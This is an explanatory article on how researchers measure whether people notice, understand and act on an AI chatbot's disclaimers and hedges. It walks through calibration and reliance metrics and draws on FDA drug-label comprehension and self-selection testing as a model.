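# Measuring whether people understand an AI system's stated limitations and uncertainty

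## What it takes for a caveat to be understood

Companies that offer AI chatbots warn users that the answers can be wrong. These warnings range from small print near the text box to a phrase expressing doubt inside an answer. A caveat is any statement, by or about an AI system, that the system may be wrong, is unsure or is weak at something. Researchers can test whether people understand caveats and whether understanding them changes what people believe and do. Such tests easily go wrong, mostly because "understand" can mean several things.

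A woman with a bad back asks a chatbot how many ibuprofen tablets she can take in a day. A banner above the conversation reads, "AI can make mistakes. Check important info." The chatbot answers, "I'm not certain, but the limit is probably six, and it may be lower if you have kidney problems," and she takes six tablets.

The fact that she took six tablets doesn't show whether the caveats failed. She may have looked straight at the word "six" and never at the banner. Or she may have read every word, remembered that a recent blood test showed healthy kidneys, checked the figure against the leaflet in the packet, and taken six because they matched.

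### Why the answer might be wrong

The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece. Its developers first fit it to an enormous body of writing (pretraining), then adjust it to give more useful and accurate answers (post-training). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace plausible falsehoods to both stages. Pretraining favours text that resembles the examples. When a fact follows no pattern and rarely appears in those examples, such as a stranger's birthday, a false version resembles them about as closely as the true one. Post-training could correct for this by favouring "I don't know", but developers mostly grade models the way schools grade exams, with a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right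 therefore has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores 0.

Newer "reasoning systems", which generate intermediate steps before the final answer, do better in mathematics, coding and science, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Kalai and colleagues' argument also applies to these systems.

A language model's prose doesn't show whether a dose it gives is right, because grammar and tone follow strong patterns and the model writes a wrong dose as fluently as a right one. The same process also produces any "I'm not certain" in front of the dose. That phrase may reflect a real gap in the information the model has, or it may just be how people tend to write about medicine.

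### Four forms of caveat

The banner is a standing disclaimer that appears with every answer, so it carries no information about ibuprofen. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish general warnings that AI makes mistakes from guidance to check the results. The seven-word banner in the example contains both.

A description of known weaknesses goes into more detail. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists fabricated quotes and citations among the typical errors, explains that the training data stop at a certain date, and warns that the model may express high confidence in incorrect answers. A similar page from Anthropic, *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?*, also advises users to scrutinize anything high-stakes. Both pages are separate from the chat, so the woman would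 have to go looking for them. Neither mentions medicine, so she would also have to work out for herself that the warnings apply to a dose.

A hedge is wording within an answer that signals doubt about it, such as "I'm not certain, but". Linguists contrast hedges with strengtheners such as "I am sure that", according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models express doubt. A hedge can cover a whole answer or a single clause, and it isn't always clear which. In the ibuprofen answer, "probably" could apply only to the number six or also to the remark about kidneys.

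Finally, the chatbot could have shown its doubt as a number ("70% confident") or by highlighting the doubtful figure in orange. The number may be the model's own statement of how sure it is, which researchers call verbalized confidence (a term that also covers hedges). Software can also compute a score from the probabilities the model gave to each word, or from how well several answers to the same question agree. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists these and other methods, but an orange "six" looks the same on the screen whichever method is used.

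Researchers can measure the calibration of hedges and scores, meaning how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right, because hedges and scores can vary from answer to answer. They can't do this with a standing disclaimer, since it stays the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

### From the screen to the decision

Psychologists who study the labels on chemicals and machinery faced the same problem long before chatbots, and the model they use most, Michael Wogalter's communication-human information processing model (C-HIP), carries over well. Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002), in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, describe it as a chain. A source sends a message through a channel to a receiver, where it must pass through attention, comprehension, attitudes and beliefs, and motivation before it leads to behaviour. Mayhorn and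 Wogalter, in *Preface to the Special Issue*, divide attention into two stages, turning to a warning and staying with it, and stress that a block at any stage can stop the rest. The computer scientist Lorrie Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, adapted the chain to messages from software and added, among other things, the ability to recognize that a message applies to the situation at hand.

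There are six steps in all: noticing a caveat, reading it, understanding it, applying it to one's own case, believing it and acting on it. The woman with the bad back can fail at any step, even after completing the earlier ones.

A user may not notice a caveat in a banner that appears every time she opens the chatbot. People stop noticing what they see often, which the literature on warnings calls habituation. A hedge is harder to miss because it is in the sentence that answers her question.

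She may notice the caveat without reading it, taking it for the small print that companies put everywhere. Even with the hedge, she may treat the first few words as filler and start reading properly at "six".

A user may read a caveat to the end and still misunderstand it. Wogalter and colleagues define comprehension as grasping the meaning that a warning's designers wanted to convey. The user might think "mistakes" means spelling errors. She might take a hedge for politeness, which is a sensible guess, since people hedge out of politeness as well as doubt. Or she might read the caveat as a recommendation of the system. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes participants who read AI disclaimers as signs of honesty or self-awareness. One participant found the information more credible because the system seemed aware of its limitations.

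A correct reading is usually easier to define for a drum label than for an AI system's caveat. Wogalter and colleagues ask for four things in a warning: a signal word such as CAUTION, the hazard, the consequences of ignoring it, and an instruction for avoiding it. They want the consequences to be explicit, as in "Severe lung injury can result" rather than just a mention of injury. The chatbot's banner has a loosely stated hazard and a loose instruction, but no consequences. "Can make mistakes" is also equally true of a system that errs once in a million answers and one that errs in every other answer, so anyone testing comprehension of the banner must first decide what a correct reading would be. The hedge is a stranger case because no person chose its words. The closest thing to a correct reading is probably the rate at which answers with that wording are right.

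Even if she grasps the meaning, she may not apply it to herself. She may have heard only about invented court cases, and not realize that a number on a medicine could also be an error. Or she may understand that the limit is lower for people with kidney problems but not count herself among them, although her doctor mentioned a slightly low result last spring. Cranor calls this step knowledge transfer. She points out that it may be unnecessary when a warning appears automatically just as the software detects a hazard, since the user then doesn't have to work out when it applies. A hedge on a doubtful figure is fairly close to such a warning, if it appears in the right places. With a standing disclaimer, the reader must decide for every answer whether it is one of the unreliable ones.

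People can also understand a caveat without believing it. Ulmer and colleagues note that, in conversation generally, comprehending a statement does not mean believing or doubting it. The woman can understand that the banner implies her dose might be wrong, yet assume it is there only because the company's lawyers wanted it. Her own experience may support that view. Cranor notes that users lose trust in an indicator with a record of false alarms, and a standing disclaimer appears with every correct answer too, so it can seem like a constant false alarm to someone whose answers have mostly been fine.

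She may believe it all and still take the tablets because the pharmacy is shut and her back hurts. She may intend to phone in the morning and forget. The psychologist James Reason, whose classification of errors Cranor borrows, would call that a lapse. He would call it a mistake if her plan couldn't reach its goal, such as asking the same chatbot "are you sure?" and accepting a yes. Longer answers give readers more to do. Mei and colleagues write that "seeing uncertainty is not the same as managing it." In their account, readers have to find what the doubt is about, judge what it means and choose a response, often with many doubtful claims on one page and no time to check them all.

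Cranor warns that people skip and repeat steps, so the order shouldn't be taken too literally. Beliefs can matter even before someone reads a warning. Mont'Alvão and Kim, in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of Safety Beliefs about Products and Warnings*, observe that people who think a product is safer than it is are less likely to look for a warning or read it. So a user may not notice a banner because it is poorly placed, or because she trusts the chatbot and has no reason to look, in which case a larger font wouldn't help.

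### Display, comprehension and effect

The chain contains three questions that are easy to confuse. Did the caveat appear? Did the person understand it? Did it change anything?

A presence check shows only whether a caveat appeared. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), for example, covers 35,055 answers that 41 language models gave to mental health questions, and it includes a count of how many said the model was not qualified to give medical advice. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) similarly tracks medical disclaimers in model answers over several years. These counts are useful because a caveat that never appears can't inform anyone, and a presence check may be enough to settle whether a company met a legal duty to disclose. But the counts involved no users, so they don't show whether people would notice a caveat, understand it or respond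 to it.

A comprehension test asks people who have seen the caveat a question with a correct answer, and the comprehension rate is the share who get it right. Measuring the caveat's effect requires comparing people who saw it with people who didn't, either on what they believe about the AI's answer or on reliance, meaning whether they act on it. A caveat can change what people believe without changing what they do. For example, the woman may trust the figure of six less and still take six tablets.

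Wogalter and colleagues would ideally judge every warning by whether people comply with it in real settings, but they grant that cost and danger usually rule this out, and that testers then use ratings, recall and stated intentions instead. With AI caveats, it is also hard to define compliance. People who follow the instruction on a drum of solvent to wear gloves are nearly always right to do so, but no fixed behaviour is right for a chatbot. A user who rejected every answer would never accept a wrong one (overreliance), but she would also reject all the right ones (underreliance).

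This is also why a person can understand a caveat and reasonably ignore it. Suppose the woman expects one answer in fifty to be wrong, and a check takes her five minutes. She then spends about four hours checking for each error she catches, which is too long for a film's release date but worthwhile for a dose that could damage her kidneys. If she ignores the banner when she asks about films and heeds it when she asks about ibuprofen, she has arguably understood it better than someone who does the same thing every time. She may also have already thought that chatbots err about this often. Reading the banner again then gives her no reason to change her mind, and an experiment will find no effect even if she understands it perfectly. Such a null result is hard to interpret unless the experimenters also asked what she took the banner to mean and what she believed beforehand.

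People can also act on a warning without understanding it. Wogalter and colleagues report that signal words and the colour red raise the level of hazard people perceive. This can happen whether or not people take in the rest of the label. If a red triangle appears next to the word "six", the woman may return the packet to the cupboard without knowing whether the triangle means that the figure is doubtful or refers to some general rule about medicines. An experiment that counted only tablets would record this as a success. But she would have done the same if the figure had been correct, and she may trust the next answer if it has no triangle.

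## How understanding, belief and reliance are measured

Researchers measure understanding, belief and reliance separately, each with its own formulas.

Understanding has the simplest formula:

comprehension rate = people who answer the test question correctly ÷ people tested

Testers still have to decide whom to include when they calculate a comprehension rate. Suppose 100 people are shown a banner with a caveat, 40 notice it, and 30 of those can say what it means. The rate is 30% of everyone shown the banner, or 75% of those who noticed it. Some people would also have answered correctly without the caveat, because they guessed well or already knew that chatbots make mistakes. Testers can estimate how many by giving the same test to a group that hasn't seen the caveat.

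An invented example makes the other measures easier to follow. A system gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. It puts a caveat on 40 of them, and 20 of those 40 are wrong. Answers with the caveat are therefore right half the time, while answers without it are right five times out of six (50 of 60). For this system, a comprehension question about how often answers with the caveat are right has a definite answer, which is half the time.

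### Beliefs about single answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely a language model's answers were to be right, and compared these estimates with the model's confidence. They scored people's estimates for calibration and for discrimination, which is how well the estimates separated right answers from wrong ones.

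Their measure of calibration was the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence (0–20%, 20–40% and so on), then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (nₖ ÷ N) × |confidenceₖ − accuracyₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k and N is the total. An ECE of 0 means confidence and accuracy match in every bin.

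The measure of discrimination was the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. For every possible confidence cut-off, the curve plots the share of right answers above the cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it. The AUC is the chance that a randomly picked right answer got more confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half.

AUC = (pairs in which the right answer got more confidence + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (right answers × wrong answers)

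A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose one reader puts the chance of being right at 70% for every answer from the invented system. Her ECE is 0, since 70% of the answers are right, but her AUC is only 0.5. A second reader gives 83% to answers without a caveat and 50% to answers with one. His ECE is also about 0, and his AUC is 0.69, the most that anyone could get from the caveat alone. A third reader gives 95% and 60%. She ranks the answers in the same order as the second reader, so her AUC is still 0.69, but she is overconfident about both groups and her ECE rises to 0.11. If a study reported only calibration, the first reader would get a perfect score even though she ignored the caveat.

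Steyvers and colleagues note that ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the same score can come from either or a mixture. Each of their participants judged only 40 answers, too few to fill the bins, so the researchers calculated AUC for each person but ECE for whole groups, where one person's overconfidence can cancel out another's underconfidence.

### Paying for accurate probabilities

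Both scores assume that people report what they believe. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to sign a pledge to do their best and paid them a flat fee of $8 or $5, so participants earned the same whether they thought hard about every number or clicked 50% forty times. A caveat in an experiment also hints at what the experimenter expects, and under a flat fee participants lose no money by reporting a lower number to match.

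A bonus helps only if people can expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. Suppose a reader believes an answer is 70% likely to be right, and the experimenter pays her £1 multiplied by the probability she gave to whatever turns out to be true. She can expect to earn 58p if she reports 70% and 70p if she reports 100%, so she has a reason to exaggerate.

Under a proper scoring rule, people expect to earn the most by reporting exactly what they believe. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which goes back to a score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

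payment = £1 × (1 − (p − x)²)

Here p is the reported probability, and x is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reader who believes the answer is 70% likely to be right now expects to earn 79 pence if she reports 70%, 75 pence if she reports 50%, and 70 pence if she reports 100%.

The incentive is weak near her true belief, since reporting 80% would cost her only a penny. The rule also assumes that she cares only about her average winnings. If she dislikes risk, she can report something nearer 50% to narrow the gap between her possible payouts. Experimenters can address this by paying in chances to win a fixed prize, but that payment rule is harder for participants to understand than most caveats.

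How participants are paid matters most when measuring calibration. If people raise all their probability estimates by the same amount, their expected calibration error (ECE) changes, but the order of the answers and the AUC stay the same. When participants paid a flat fee appear badly calibrated, it is hard to know how much of the error reflects their beliefs and how much reflects a lack of effort.

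### Agreement, trust and reliance

Better beliefs don't always lead to better decisions. Steyvers and colleagues found that matching a model's wording to its confidence improved people's calibration and discrimination but not the accuracy of the answers they went on to choose. Reliance therefore needs its own measures, and a common one is agreement:

agreement = final answers that match the system's ÷ all answers

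People can give the same answers as an AI system without seeing its output, so only how much more often they agree when they do see it is evidence of reliance. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with medical questions in which participants without AI matched the system's answers an estimated 58% of the time, compared with 81% for those who saw its unhedged answers.

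When the answer is a number, researchers can ask for an estimate before and after the advice and calculate how far the person moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the woman with the bad back first guesses that the limit is eight tablets, reads the chatbot's answer of six and settles on seven, the weight is 0.5. The formula doesn't work if her first guess is also six, because it then divides by zero. It also gives the same result whether six is right or wrong.

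Questionnaires about people's reliance on AI are a poor substitute for observing their behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice. In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants said they had used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, depending on the group, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as using the source.

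Agreement and trust also leave out whether the system was right. Two other rates include it:

overreliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

underreliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

Suppose three people use the invented system. User A accepts every answer. User B accepts a random 60% of the answers. User C accepts only the 60 answers without a caveat.

| | User A | User B | User C |
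|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30 of 30 | about 18 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 0 of 70 | about 28 of 70 | 20 of 70 |
| Overreliance | 100% | 60% | 33% |
| Underreliance | 0% | 40% | 29% |

If B and C used to behave like A, an experimenter who measured agreement would see it fall from 100% to 60% in both. A trust questionnaire might not distinguish them either, since both could truthfully say they trust the system less than before. But B would have made the same choices without the caveats. He accepts more wrong answers than C and rejects more right ones.

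Researchers need the rates of both overreliance and underreliance but don't always report them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should. Thirteen reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance.

### Four cells and random assignment

These two rates can't show whether the caveat affected which answers a user accepted. Suppose User D is a pharmacist who never looks at caveats but knows enough to reject 20 of the 30 wrong answers. She also rejects 20 right ones. Her overreliance and underreliance are 33% and 29%, the same as C's. To tell C and D apart, a researcher has to split the answers by whether they had a caveat as well as by whether they were correct.

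| Answers accepted | No caveat, right (50) | No caveat, wrong (10) | Caveat, right (20) | Caveat, wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 50 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| User B | about 30 | about 6 | about 12 | about 12 |
| User C | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| User D | 36 | 3 | 14 | 7 |

C's choices always follow the caveat. D accepts about 70% of the right answers and about a third of the wrong ones, whether or not there is a caveat.

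Comparing the four cells can still mislead if the system determines which answers carry caveats. A good system puts them on hard questions, and a pharmacist may be warier of those anyway. To isolate the caveat's effect, the experimenter has to randomly assign people to see the same answer with or without it. The effect is the difference in acceptance between the two groups, and it should be calculated separately for right and wrong answers. If acceptance falls equally for both, people are probably treating the caveat as an instruction to reject the answer, which helps only when the system puts caveats on answers that are likely to be wrong. If acceptance falls further for wrong answers, the caveat has probably led people to check.

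Kim and colleagues' experiment comes close to this ideal. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, and their fictional AI system answered four correctly. Two groups saw hedges on a random half of the answers, a third saw AI answers without hedges, and a fourth saw no AI answers. The third group is a useful comparison because an unhedged answer may seem more reliable to people who have just seen hedges on others. But researchers cannot randomly assign correctness to a fixed answer. The right and wrong answers were to different questions, with only four of each, so a difference in how people responded to them could come from the questions themselves.

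*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of explanations for AI advice, shows how pooling the cells can mislead. Explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often participants followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. User B could make a similar gain by accepting a random 80% of answers instead of 60%. He would then accept right answers or reject wrong ones 62 times instead of 54, because most of the system's answers are right.

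### Asking for the person's own answer first

Some of the right answers that B accepts may be ones he would have given anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to answer alone, show them the AI's advice, and let them answer again. They count only the cases in which the person and the AI start out disagreeing and one of them is right:

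relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person started wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person started right and the advice was wrong

In one study, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, earning 12 cents for each correct decision. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose 16 reviews for each person so that it was right on half. Without explanations, participants switched to correct advice only 30% of the time and resisted wrong advice 72% of the time. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, the rate of switching to correct advice rose to 39%, an increase of borderline statistical significance, while the rate of resisting wrong advice changed little.

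Having people answer before they see the AI's advice changes the task, as Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge. People may stick to their first answer, which could explain why they took so little of the right advice. Kim and colleagues avoided the method because they didn't expect participants to be able to answer their questions unaided. In Schemmer and colleagues' study, each ratio also rests on about four cases per person, because working alone, participants were right on only slightly more than half the reviews.

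Both ratios leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can infer reliance from a match, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out. This is a further problem for measuring the effect of caveats, which could be especially useful in those cases. If the woman already believes that the limit is six tablets and the chatbot says "I'm not certain, but probably six", the hedge may be the only thing that makes her check. Raees and Papangelis describe a rival scheme, the "dominance view", that classifies every combination of first answer, advice and final answer, but only two of their 22 studies used it.

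A more recent refinement separates skill from general willingness to accept advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, borrow two quantities from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

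The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling right advice from wrong, and a negative c means the person leans towards accepting advice. User B's d′ is 0 and User C's is about 1. Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the AI adopted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. They conclude that people are poor at telling right advice from wrong and too reluctant to take advice.

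The formula doesn't work for User A, because z of 100% is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a common correction: add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. With this correction, User A still gets a d′ of about 0.3 for accepting everything, only because there are more right answers than wrong ones.

### Comparing people with a rational user

The formula for overreliance judges decisions in hindsight. C accepts answers that are right five times out of six, which is usually a sensible bet, but the formula still counts the ten wrong ones against her. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe a contradiction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. When people with an AI's help do better than they would alone but worse than the AI, they apparently followed it too seldom. Yet researchers who count errors often find that most of the loss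 came from accepting wrong advice, and call this overreliance.

Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an imaginary rational user who knows how often the AI is right in each kind of case. The comparison requires a payoff for each outcome. In their method, a person who rejects the AI's answer goes back to their own, and only cases where the two answers differ count towards reliance. A simpler version suits the invented system, where a user gains 1 point for accepting a right answer, loses 2 for accepting a wrong one, and gets nothing for rejecting an answer.

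Accepting everything then earns 70 − 60 = 10 points, and rejecting everything earns 0. The better of these, 10, is the baseline. A rational user who takes account of the caveat accepts only the 60 answers without one and earns 50 − 20 = 30 points, which is the benchmark. The caveat is therefore worth up to 20 points. Guo and colleagues also work out the best score that the rational user could get while accepting as many answers as the real person did, and use it to split the person's loss in two:

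reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's acceptance rate) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score at that rate − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

User A accepts every answer and earns 10 points, the most anyone can earn that way. Her reliance loss is 20 ÷ 20 = 1 and her discrimination loss is 0. User B accepts the ideal number of answers, 60, but picks them at random. He earns 42 − 36 = 6 points, while 60 well-chosen answers would have earned 30, so his reliance loss is 0 and his discrimination loss is 24 ÷ 20 = 1.2. User C's losses are both 0. If accepting a wrong answer lost a user only 1 point, A and C would both earn 40, so using the caveat would earn no more than accepting everything. An experiment with those payoffs couldn't show whether understanding the caveat helps people earn more.

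Separating how often people follow an AI from whether they follow it on the right questions can change how researchers interpret a result. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow it too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly, and most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In a hotel-review experiment, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational user could gain almost nothing by combining their own judgment with the AI's advice instead of just following the AI.

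Guo and colleagues designed the method for a choice between two answers, and they acknowledge that it doesn't suit estimates that can fall anywhere in between. It is also harder to apply when every case is a different piece of text, because the researcher can't observe how often the AI is right in identical cases. Guo and colleagues deal with this by calculating an upper and a lower bound for the benchmark. Chatbots pose a more basic difficulty because, as Raees and Papangelis point out, their output often has no single right answer. They add that researchers have barely explored how to measure reliance on such output.

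The comparison also penalizes people who have never learned how often answers with caveats are wrong. The rational user knows that half of these answers are wrong, but nobody has told User B. His discrimination loss would be 1.2 whether he ignored the caveats or noticed every one and didn't know how to interpret them. An experimenter could find out which by asking him how many of the answers with caveats he thinks are right.

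## Comprehension tests for medicine labels

Drug companies routinely put questions like that to the public. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a prescription drug over the counter usually has to show that people can understand the label, because they can buy the drug without speaking to a doctor or pharmacist. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has set out how to test a label, and most of its procedure would also work for testing an AI system's caveats.

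### Writing the questions

The FDA's guidance *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends that a company first list its "communication objectives", the messages people need to understand to use the drug safely and effectively. The primary objectives are the messages with the most serious medical consequences if people get them wrong. Each has a target comprehension rate that the label has to beat. Secondary objectives, such as a reminder to keep to a healthy diet, need no target. The company sets the objectives and targets before the test, so it can't decide after seeing the scores which messages mattered or how many right answers were enough.

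The company then recruits a wide range of people, including some with no interest in the drug. In a briefing document on the contraceptive pill Opill, the FDA (2023) reasons that anybody should be able to understand a label. The FDA typically asks for about a third of participants to have limited literacy, in line with its estimate for the population. Years of schooling don't reliably show how well someone reads, so the company has to test reading directly. The usual test is the Rapid Estimate of Adult Literacy in Medicine (REALM), in which people read 66 medical words aloud. A score below 60 counts as limited literacy and corresponds to a reading level of eighth grade or lower.

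Participants read the label at their own pace and can look back at it while they answer. Many of the questions are short scenarios. In one of the FDA's examples, a woman's son is 8 years old and weighs 52 pounds, and the participant has to work out how many teaspoons to give him. In another, a pregnant woman would like to take the drug, and the interviewer asks whether that is okay. A participant who guesses has a 50% chance of being right, so the interviewer also asks why. The company keeps the replies word for word, which lets a reviewer spot people who gave the right answer for a wrong reason.

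The FDA also advises companies not to offer "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer when it is the correct one. People who don't know the correct answer may choose it because it sounds like the right thing to do. "Check the answer" has the same problem in a test of an AI caveat, because a participant could say it in reply to every question without understanding the caveat.

### The pass mark

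For a label to pass, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval has to be above the target, not just the score itself. The FDA uses the interval because the company tests only a sample of people, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The interval is a range of comprehension rates in the wider population that are reasonably compatible with the result.

A simple formula gives an approximate interval, where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of people:

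interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Suppose the target is 85% and the company tests 300 people. If 264 answer correctly, p is 0.88 and the interval is 0.88 ± 0.037, or 84.3% to 91.7%. The lower end is under 85%, so the label fails. If 270 answer correctly, p is 0.90, the interval is 86.6% to 93.4%, and the label passes.

In the Opill case, the company and the FDA used a stricter calculation, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) method. The lower end of its interval is the population rate at which a score this high or higher would occur only 2.5% of the time. With this method, 264 correct answers give an interval of 83.8% to 91.5%, and 270 give 86.0% to 93.2%. So 264 still fails and 270 still passes, and the lowest passing score is 268.

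A small sample makes it harder to pass. If 90 of 100 people answer correctly, the exact interval runs from 82.4% to 95.1%, so a 90% score that passes with 300 people fails with 100. Even 300 is rather few for this target. If exactly 90% of the population understood the label, about 69% of 300-person tests would reach 268 correct answers. The FDA recommends a sample large enough to raise that chance to between 80% and 90%.

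Most tests have several primary objectives, and the label is supposed to pass on every one. The FDA says the target for the most important is generally 90%. If a label misses a target, reviewers weigh the consequences for people who misunderstand the message against the drug's benefits, so rejection isn't automatic.

### One message, four scores

A test of the label for Plan B, an emergency contraceptive taken after sex, shows how much the results depend on the questions. Raymond and colleagues published the study in 2002. In *Does the Drug Facts Label for nonprescription drugs meet its design objectives?*, Ryan and Costello-White (2017) call it a rare published example of label comprehension testing. Lechter (2003), an FDA reviewer, went through the results question by question in *DSRCS Review*. Interviewers met the 656 participants, women and girls aged 12 to 50, in shopping malls and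 family planning clinics in eight US cities.

One of the eleven objectives was for people to understand that Plan B is a backup and shouldn't replace regular contraception. Four questions tested this, and the correct answer to each was "no". The literacy columns cover only adults without a college degree, because the company gave the reading test only to them.

| Is this a correct use of Plan B? | Everyone | Lower literacy | Higher literacy |
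|---|---|---|---|
| As regular birth control (asked directly) | 85% | 71% | 93% |
| Every day, in place of the usual pills | 91% | 76% | 95% |
| As a couple's main method | 68% | 50% | 78% |
| By a woman whose husband complains about condoms | 47% | 37% | 54% |

The comprehension rate for this single message therefore ranged from 47% to 91%, depending on the question. Lechter gave little weight to the 47% because the scenario said that the woman planned to use Plan B "this time", which participants could reasonably have taken to mean a one-off emergency. She found no such explanation for the 68%, and recommended making the message more prominent. The interviewers hadn't asked people to explain these answers, so she couldn't tell whether each person had misunderstood the label or the question.

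Another scenario described a woman with asthma who took Plan B the day after unprotected sex. Nothing on the label ruled this out, yet only 63% said it was a correct use. Lechter suspected that people who were unsure said no to be safe. Something similar happened with side effects. Nearly everyone correctly identified nausea, but 17% failed to rule out trouble breathing and 20% failed to rule out fever. These people would have received full marks on a test that only asked them to recognize dangers. In the same way, a reader who distrusts everything an AI system says would pass a test of its caveats that only asked when not to rely on it.

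The scoring was generous too. The label was meant to tell women with severe abdominal pain to get medical care immediately. The company reported that 81% understood this, but only 11% said "immediately". The other 70% said to see or call a doctor, without saying when. For the second pill, due 12 hours after the first, 69% gave the full correct answer. The company also accepted replies such as "within 12 hours", which could mean taking the pill too early.

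Disputes over scoring continued long after the FDA published its guidance. Grindlay, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Label comprehension study for a proposed over-the-counter progestin-only pill*, report that Opill's label met the 90% target on nine of 14 primary messages among 703 people, and conclude that people understood it well. The FDA counted seven passes after excluding participants who had already discussed the label in another part of the study, which left 477, and rescoring some answers based on the verbatim replies. The company scored comprehension of the warning to ask a doctor about bleeding between periods at 93%, while the FDA scored it at 86%.

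### From understanding to choosing

Someone can correctly answer every question about a hypothetical patient and still not realize that a warning applies to them. The FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) therefore describes a second kind of test. Participants read the label and say whether it is okay for them personally to use the drug. Interviewers ask about medical history only afterwards, because earlier questions about a condition such as liver disease would show participants which warnings to look for. The company then compares each participant's answer with their medical history.

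Opill's makers ran this test on 1,772 people. These are the results by the FDA's count:

| | Drug suitable | Drug unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Said it was okay to use | 1,483 | 67 |
| Did not say so | 197 | 25 |

Of everyone tested, 1,508 people (85%) made the right choice, but most of them had no reason to avoid the drug. Of the 92 people who shouldn't have chosen it, only 25 (27%) turned it down. The FDA treats this second rate as the critical one because it measures safety.

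The company had calculated 85% for the same group, or 66 of 78 people. It disagreed with the FDA about some medical histories, and it gave credit to people who said the drug was okay for them but then chose not to buy it. The FDA objected that people can decline to buy a medicine for reasons unrelated to their health. Similarly, a user who ignores an AI system's answer may have heeded the caveat or just lost interest in the question.

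The gap between understanding a label and choosing correctly whether to take the drug was wider for lovastatin, a cholesterol drug. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* (Catlin and Brass, 2018) reports that more than 90% of people correctly answered questions about what lovastatin treats, how much to take and how often. But of 209 people FDA reviewers looked at who believed they could start taking it at once, only three met all the label's criteria, which covered age, cholesterol level, risk factors, medical history, pregnancy and other medicines.

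Having to meet several criteria explains part of the drop. If people got each of six criteria right 90% of the time, independently, about 53% would get all six right (0.9⁶), which is still far above three in 209. Another likely reason is that the label gives the required cholesterol level, but buyers have to know their own. A scenario question supplies such facts for an imaginary patient, so it doesn't test whether people know their own.

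In 2005 the FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 against selling lovastatin over the counter, The Hospitalist reported. Merck, the manufacturer, revised the label and tested the choices of more than 1,400 people in a simulated shop. According to the campaign group Public Citizen, 29% of the women who judged themselves suitable for the drug were too young for it because they were under 55. MDedge reported that the advisers voted 11 to 2 that the study hadn't shown that people could choose appropriately.

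People can also do better at choosing than at answering questions. Opill's label told women who had ever had breast cancer not to use it. Only 84% of the FDA's 477 participants understood this, below the 90% target. Many confused this instruction with a nearby warning to ask a doctor about other cancers. But when interviewers showed the same label to 206 women who had had breast cancer, 195 (95%) turned the drug down. The lower end of the confidence interval was 91%, so the label passed.

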